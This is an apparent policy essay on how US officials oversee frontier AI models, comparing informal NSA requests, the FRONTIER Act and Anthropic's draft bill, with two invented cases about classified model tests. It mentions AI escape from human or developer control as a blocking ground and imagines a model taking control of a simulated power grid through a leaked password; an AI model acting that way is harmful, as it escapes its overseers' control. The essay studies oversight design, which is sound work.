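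The NSA may have been right to ask. If a company's computers hold a method for attacking widely used encryption, a thief who stole it could do enormous damage before banks and hospitals have time to replace that encryption. A public order could also have alerted foreign spies to the research while the companies were still securing it. The companies may simply have agreed with the agency.

But the arrangement could affect many people who took no part in it. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, give it a first look at important findings, and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. It has already shared these proposals with AI companies. An independent cryptographer who uses a commercial model to look for flaws in a new cipher could lose a valuable tool without having had a chance to comment.

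VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". His article, reposted on LessWrong by interstice (2026), claims that the NSA privately "rejected or pulled back" some advanced models. If it did, that is hard to reconcile with an order that authorises no system of advance approval, unless the companies agreed each time. The claim rests on one journalist's reporting, and it is not clear which models he meant or what the NSA did to them.

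### Why is a request hard to challenge in court?

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court normally reviews only final agency action, which must have some legal effect. A government request to a company usually has none, because the company can legally refuse.

Wheatley's (2026) headline, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, uses "told", while Faisal's summary of the New York Times report uses "asked". The difference matters, and a judge would want to see exactly what the NSA wrote or said, but the public has only journalists' accounts.

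If one of the companies changed its mind about the pause and sued, the government could answer that it never ordered anything. If officials had made the request by telephone, the judge might have no administrative record to review. The government could also argue that the company had consented, as it can with a CFIUS mitigation agreement, although those agreements at least put the terms in a signed document. Trump's order would not help the company much either, because it creates no rights enforceable in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days when the order allows up to 30, the company could not sue them just for exceeding the limit.

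Events in June 2026 show how a formal measure differs from an informal request. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic, which temporarily disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models as a result. OpenAI made significant changes to its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request before releasing them. Anthropic could have challenged the export controls on constitutional grounds, though it might still have struggled in court because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. OpenAI faced no public measure, so its changes would have looked like its own business decision.

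Officials have a reason to ask for a delay rather than formally block a model's release. If they blocked the release and cited Trump's order, the developer could reply that the order specifically does not authorise them to require permission. A developer that agrees to a delay has no reason to raise that objection.

Courts sometimes find that officials coerced cooperation that was nominally voluntary. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it found objectionable. It had no power to ban them, but the Supreme Court held that its informal pressure was unconstitutional censorship. In 2024 the Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York official had coerced insurers into cutting ties with it. An AI company could make a similar argument if officials threatened it over research it wanted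 to publish. It would need to show a threat, since officials are free to persuade, and it could point to what happened to Anthropic after it refused the Defense Department's terms. It would also have to be willing to fight in court against agencies that buy its products and warn it about foreign hackers.

Outsiders would find it even harder to sue. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), social media users and two states accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs could not sue, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing content. The independent cryptographer would have the same problem, because an AI company might well restrict code-breaking on its own initiative.

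A defender of the voluntary system could argue that a company doesn't need a judge to protect it from something it freely agreed to, and that a licensing system might be slower and more burdensome for everyone. This is persuasive when the company really is free to refuse, but less persuasive when a company that refuses could lose government business. It also doesn't address people outside the agreement.

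### Could an auditor get in?

The Commerce Department's inspector general could demand CAISSI's test results and any instructions its staff received from the White House. But if senior staff and their files move to the White House, which has no inspector general, the Commerce inspector general may lose access to much of the evidence. Any audit of the NSA's tests would probably fall to inspectors general in the Defense Department, and the Secretary of Defense can block their audits on security grounds.

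GAO could start with management, as it did at CFIUS. It could ask whether $10 million is enough, why the centre has no permanent director, and who actually supervises its staff.

The Freedom of Information Act allows lawsuits even without final agency action. Anyone can request the framework from an agency that holds it and sue if the agency refuses. Officials might argue that it contains confidential business information or internal advice, but they could not use the exemption for classified documents because they have not classified it. A judge could read it and order them to release the parts that the law does not protect. The requester might get a heavily redacted copy, but smaller developers would learn more than they know now even from the headings.

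Restarting CAISI's public reports would be simpler. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes vehicles into walls and publishes the results. CAISI could not publish everything, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network might help criminals do the same. But it could publish which models it tested, what kinds of risk it looked for and whether the developer fixed the problems. Outside researchers could then compare those findings with the companies' claims.

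Journalists have done much of the visible checking so far. They revealed the plan to keep the framework private, the White House's influence over CAISSI and the request to pause cryptography research, mostly with help from unnamed sources. The White House did not answer questions from Axios about the framework or from the Associated Press about CAISSI.

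## Which checks would a hybrid AI overseer need?

A federal body that could block AI models on secret evidence would need an outsider who can check its classified tests within days. It would also need a duty to tell someone when it lets a dangerous model through. The main AI safety bill in Congress provides neither, although it would give developers more formal rights against the government than they have now.

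### What are the bills?

The main bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July 2026. It would let the Commerce Secretary stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

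Anthropic has written a rival draft, based on a policy framework it published in June (Anthropic, 2026). The company shared the draft with a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16. The table relies on accounts of the draft in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

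| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
| Harm that justifies a block | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Nearly the same |
| Causes that count | Help with weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or serious crimes, escape from human control | Bioweapons, cyberattacks, escape from the developer's control |
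| Role of the court | Reviews final orders in Washington, sets a timetable within 10 days of a lawsuit, has no deadline to rule | Decides before any block, without deferring to officials |
| Classified evidence | The developer sees everything the Secretary relied on, with no exception for secrets | No provision reported |
| Reports to Congress | Within three days of each order, and every six months | No provision reported |
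| Inspector general | No special role in emergency orders | No provision reported |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds similar thresholds of harm in all the current American bills. These two bills differ mostly in who decides and when.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The Secretary must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. A provisional order expires after 45 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on a fresh finding. The developer can demand a hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the Secretary has to justify the order. But courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, unless the developer argues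 that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A developer who complains, as Ralls did, that officials withheld the evidence might therefore have to wait more than a month to see a judge.

The bill may not give developers as much access to secret evidence as it appears to. At the hearing, the developer is entitled to "all information on which the Secretary relied", whereas Ralls and Hesai won access only to unclassified evidence. But the bill sets up no closed procedure for the hearing or the court. If the NSA refused to release a test, the Secretary could rely on a one-page unclassified summary of it and give the developer only that page.

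Another clause gives officials a reason to keep their methods secret. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding, but only if the Secretary has published methods for judging that kind of risk. An unpublished NSA test therefore does not trigger the duty.

Congress would hear about an order much sooner than it hears about a CFIUS decision. The notice would go to the commerce and judiciary committees of each chamber and could include a classified annex. It would not go to the intelligence committees, which are more used to reading classified material.

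The FRONTIER Act would also restrict the informal methods that officials use now. No other official, including the President, could limit a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue an official who tried. This ban could cover a telephone request that had the same effect as an order. But officials could avoid it by giving a different reason, and it would help only developers willing to sue the government.

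Obernolte and Trahan's earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have written CAISI into law as part of the Commerce Department, according to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Rep. Trahan's office. Developers would have had to report serious safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, according to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Rep. Obernolte's office. The FRONTIER Act gives this kind of work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

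In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were writing their own bill in September. Semafor thought it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027, but the senators had not released the text. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological and nuclear threats.

### Should officials act before a judge agrees?

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. Hashim reports that the judge would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

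Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the general approach in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers.

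Mowshowitz replied that some AI mistakes can't be undone, so officials need to stop the model first and argue afterwards. He pointed out that the workplace-safety law itself lets a judge issue a temporary order before the employer has been heard. (Such an order lasts at most five days.)

Mowshowitz is right about irreversible releases. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and a later court order can't retrieve the copies. A block of a few days does the developer much less harm. But Anthropic's worry about abuse is also reasonable, given how the Defense Department treated the company.

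Congress could meet both concerns by letting the Secretary act first, as in the FRONTIER Act, and then having a judge decide promptly without deference, as in Anthropic's draft. The FRONTIER Act instead has judges apply the forgiving "arbitrary" or "capricious" standard. Under that standard, a judge who treated the Secretary's doubts about an unpredictable model as the D.C. Circuit majority treated the Defense Department's doubts about Claude might uphold nearly any order about that model.

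It is unclear how firmly Anthropic's draft would confine the government to this one procedure. Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino writes that it would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. If Cimino is right, officials who doubted they could persuade a judge could still use those powers to get a model taken offline.

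### What is different about evidence on AI?

A CFIUS file about a buyer's links to a foreign army may stay accurate for years, but a test of an AI model can be out of date within weeks if the developer retrains the model or adds a filter. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order also covers modified versions of the model unless it provides otherwise, so an order based on an old test can keep a much safer version off the market until somebody applies to have the order lifted.

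Competitors also catch up. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* recounts that Emil Michael, the defence official, argued that other companies' models would soon have the same dangerous hacking skills as Anthropic's Mythos. A few weeks later David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already about as capable. If officials had blocked only Mythos, the block would soon have helped OpenAI more than it protected the public.

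Courts can hardly keep up with AI development. Judge Lin moved quickly in Anthropic's case, but it still took her more than five months to reach a final ruling. By then, the company had launched a new generation of models.

Secrecy can also put either side at a disadvantage. When CFIUS reviews a foreign buyer, intelligence agencies may know more about the buyer's hidden ties than the buyer's own American lawyers do. When the NSA tests a model, the developer usually knows far more about how it was trained and what it can do. That makes the developer's reply more valuable under Mathews v. Eldridge. But the government also depends on the developer for much of its information. Mowshowitz notes that, under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only observer inside the company.

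Publishing a test could help attackers and let developers rehearse for it. These are good reasons not to publish the test, but weaker reasons to hide it from the developer's own engineers, who already have the model and could discover most of what it can do. Some of them may also have clearances. Anthropic had a top-secret facility clearance when the Defense Department excluded it, so officials could have shown it a classified report.

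Independent experts with clearances are harder to find. Many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors who are independent of the industry, and the office that licenses those auditors would have to hire from the same small group of experts. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an article on LessWrong, lists the office's duties, including reading incident reports, setting standards and advising the Secretary on emergency orders.

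Anthropic's draft is weak in a different way because its evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price.

### What have scholars proposed?

In *A Tale of Two Statutes*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, Berg proposes safeguards for CFIUS before, during and after a review. The idea comes from sanctions law, which requires the President to declare an emergency before using sanctions, report to Congress while using them, and answer to the courts afterwards. For CFIUS, Berg suggests a clearer definition of national security, better communication with Congress and limited judicial review. Berg reasons that each safeguard covers a period when the others can't help.

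The main objection comes from the early history of CFIUS. Before 1988, a President who wanted to block a takeover first had to declare a national emergency, which amounted to a hostile statement about the buyer's country. Few Presidents wanted to do that over a single company, and one writer called the early committee a "paper tiger". It met six times in its first four years and considered two deals. Berg accepts that the particular safeguards in sanctions law may not suit CFIUS. An AI law with a demanding definition of danger could also keep officials from acting, because they might not find a risk "imminent" enough until it was too late.

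In 2007 the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Neal Katyal proposed a national security court of life-tenured federal judges to oversee the detention of suspected terrorists. A similar court for security regulation could keep staff with security clearances and learn the technology, and its judges might spot a weak claim sooner than judges who rarely hear such cases.

But a specialised court needs enough cases to become good at its job. In 1996 Congress created a court to deport suspected terrorists using classified evidence, and it received no cases in its first two decades. Judges who mostly hear from security officials may also come to share their assumptions. The FRONTIER Act offers a reasonable compromise by sending every challenge to the ordinary trial court in Washington, where judges would hear all the AI cases as well as many other cases that the government loses.

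The 1996 law also provided for an American version of the special advocate, a cleared lawyer who would challenge secret evidence on behalf of a permanent resident. For AI, Congress would need to add a technical expert, because most lawyers could not tell a sound test from a bad one. The usual ban on consulting the client would be an even bigger problem, because cleared experts are scarce and an advocate who needs technical help may have no one else to ask.

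In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that government agencies that already keep their work secret are now using AI systems nobody can fully explain, so outsiders face two layers of opacity. One of her suggestions is to treat the riskiest uses like covert action, with high-level approval and notice to Congress. She has also argued that technology companies and foreign allies can act as checks, because they know some of the secrets and can object.

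A senior official who has to approve a decision personally can't later say that nobody was responsible for it. But covert-action notices left Senator Rockefeller with a secret he could neither evaluate nor discuss. Companies are also unreliable checks when the government buys their products. Several AI companies knew about the NSA's request to pause cryptography research, but the public learned of it from journalists.

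### An invented case: the test is wrong

Both cases here are invented. They assume that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as written and that the NSA still runs classified tests.

A developer called Halden is two days from releasing a new model. In an NSA test, the model takes over a simulated power grid without human help. The testers had left an administrator's password in a file that the model could read, so it logged in instead of breaking in. Halden's engineers would recognise the mistake from the test log, but the log is classified.

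| Day | What happens | What Halden knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary blocks the release without warning and explains in writing why there was no time | A general description of the risk |
| 3 | Four congressional committees receive the order and its basis, partly in a classified annex | No more than before |
| 5 | Halden asks for a hearing | No more than before |
| 35 | Commerce must have held the hearing and decided | The full test log, or perhaps only a summary |
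| 40 | The Secretary issues a final order and publishes it with redactions | The Secretary's reasons, perhaps without the secret parts |
| 41 | Halden sues | The same |
| 51 | The judge must have set a timetable | Whatever else the judge orders officials to release |
| 90 | The judge may not have ruled, and the order has 40 days left | Possibly still not how the test worked |

If officials give Halden the log, somebody will probably find the password and the case will end by day 35. If they give it a summary, Halden may spend the hearing proving that its model is bad at breaking into control systems, which is true but doesn't explain the test result. A judge who reads the log alone will see that the model ended up in control of the grid. The committees have the annex but no particular reason to doubt it, and an inspector general's audit would probably take longer than 90 days.

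A cleared expert could act much sooner. Suppose Congress set up a standing panel and required one of its members to examine the test within a week of any order. On day 4 the expert notices the password, and on day 6 the testers repeat the test without it. If the model now fails and officials have no other evidence, the Secretary has to lift the order. If it still succeeds, the order rests on much better evidence, and Halden has less reason to sue. Either way, the expert does not have to tell Halden anything about the test.

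Courts could appoint the panel, as the surveillance court appoints its outside lawyers, so that the President could not dismiss its members at will. But the panel could not settle every dispute by repeating a test. For example, Halden might accept the result but argue that its filters would stop real users from doing the same thing. The expert would then have to ask Halden for information, and Halden could infer more about the secret test from each question.

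Mistakes like this may be common even if the NSA's tests are good. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. It will flag 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged models will be safe. Officials who know this should want a quick second look before they keep a model off the market for months.

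Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to convince a judge before Halden's release date. The judge might have asked how the test worked and exposed the mistake before anyone lost money. But if the test had been right, Halden might have released a dangerous model before the judge ruled.

The Cato Institute noted that officials gave no public explanation for the export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the evidence was good. Mowshowitz thinks the episode did lasting damage to relations with allies and the reputation of American technology. He wants the government to be able to act quickly, but would prefer a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

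### A second invented case: nobody reports the danger

In the second case, a classified test shows that a model from another developer, Corvane, can guide an amateur through some of the hardest steps in making a biological weapon. Corvane promises to add a filter. Officials decide that this is enough and allow the release without testing the filter, which works badly.

The FRONTIER Act has no approval step, so on day 0 officials don't issue an order, and they don't have to write down why. On day 3 Congress receives nothing, because only orders trigger a notice. Congress gets a report every six months on how the Secretary used the emergency powers, but the report need not mention a decision not to use them.

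If Corvane is large enough, it must have a licensed auditor, who has to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But the auditor hasn't seen the NSA's test. Even if the auditor finds the same danger in the second week, the warning goes to the Secretary, whose officials already know about the danger. The emergency provisions do not require the Secretary to answer the auditor or tell Congress about the warning.

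Around day 30, a worried NSA tester might go to an inspector general, but lawyers could argue that a safety test of a private company's product is not an "urgent concern" that must reach Congress. The Commerce Department's inspector general could start an audit without anyone's permission, but has no reason to choose this model over dozens of others. Nobody is likely to have standing to sue. By day 90, Corvane's customers have used the model for three months, and other developers may have trained their own models on its answers.

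An official who blocks a model therefore has to notify Congress, hold a hearing if the developer asks for one, and defend any final order in court, while an official who lets a dangerous model through has to do none of these. Letting the model through may still be the right decision, because a good filter can be safer than a long delay that sends users to a worse model. But if it is the wrong decision, the first outsiders to find out might be people harmed with the model's help.

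Congress could fix much of this with a short record, which officials would have to sign whenever a model crosses a danger threshold in a government test and they do not issue an order. In Corvane's case it would work like this:

- On day 1, a named official records the test result, the reason for not blocking the model, and the safeguards that the decision depends on.
- By day 3, the commerce and intelligence committees receive the record together with the test result, so that the same people can compare the two.
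- By day 14, an expert from the cleared panel tests the model again with Corvane's filter switched on, and discovers that it works badly.
- By day 30, the Government Accountability Office or an inspector general receives a list of all such records and picks some to examine.
- On day 90, officials report whether the safeguards have held.

The public could be told how many models crossed the threshold and how many of those models officials blocked, without learning anything about the tests. If 30 models had dangerous results and officials blocked none of them, legislators would have good reason to ask why.

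Officials could still evade the duty by setting the threshold very high or describing a test result vaguely. This would be harder if an expert saw a random sample of all tests, including those officials considered harmless. The record might also make officials too cautious, since each would worry about having signed a decision that led to a disaster. But companies that want to release their models already press officials to be less cautious, so a little more caution may do no harm.

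Legislators who received the record would face the same restrictions as those who receive CFIUS's certificates. The record would be more useful to a committee that could hold up funding or write new laws, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could, than to one that could only ask for a briefing.

### What would more review cost?

The most serious objection to these checks is that they cause delay. If a model can help someone shut down hospitals, officials should not have to wait for a panel of experts to meet before they act. That is a good reason to put the checks after the emergency order, as in both invented cases, but not to leave them out. The expert in Halden's case would not have delayed the block by even an hour. Reviews also take testers' time, and an agency with ten good testers can't have half of them defending old results.

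The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss, because a stolen method for attacking a power grid would be very valuable to a foreign spy. Having a small panel read tests on government premises would add less risk than sending documents to law firms and congressional offices. Congress could also limit what each reader sees. A committee may need to know that a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but not which commands it used.

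The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry opposed the audits and data-sharing in the Great American AI Act. But some critics of regulation dislike unexplained government action even more. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who both favor light regulation. After the June export controls, they argued that arbitrary and unexplained interventions would make companies delay new models. A quick and predictable review might therefore speed up some releases.

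More procedure can also favour the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act requires its most expensive audits only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But the Secretary can issue an emergency order against any developer whose model used enough computing power, whatever its revenue. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and a small one might have no cleared engineers, no office in Washington and only one product to sell. Anthropic could afford to fight the Defense Department in two courts at once, but a small company with a strong case might run out of money before a judge set a timetable. Small companies would therefore benefit most from a government-paid expert who started work without waiting for a lawsuit.
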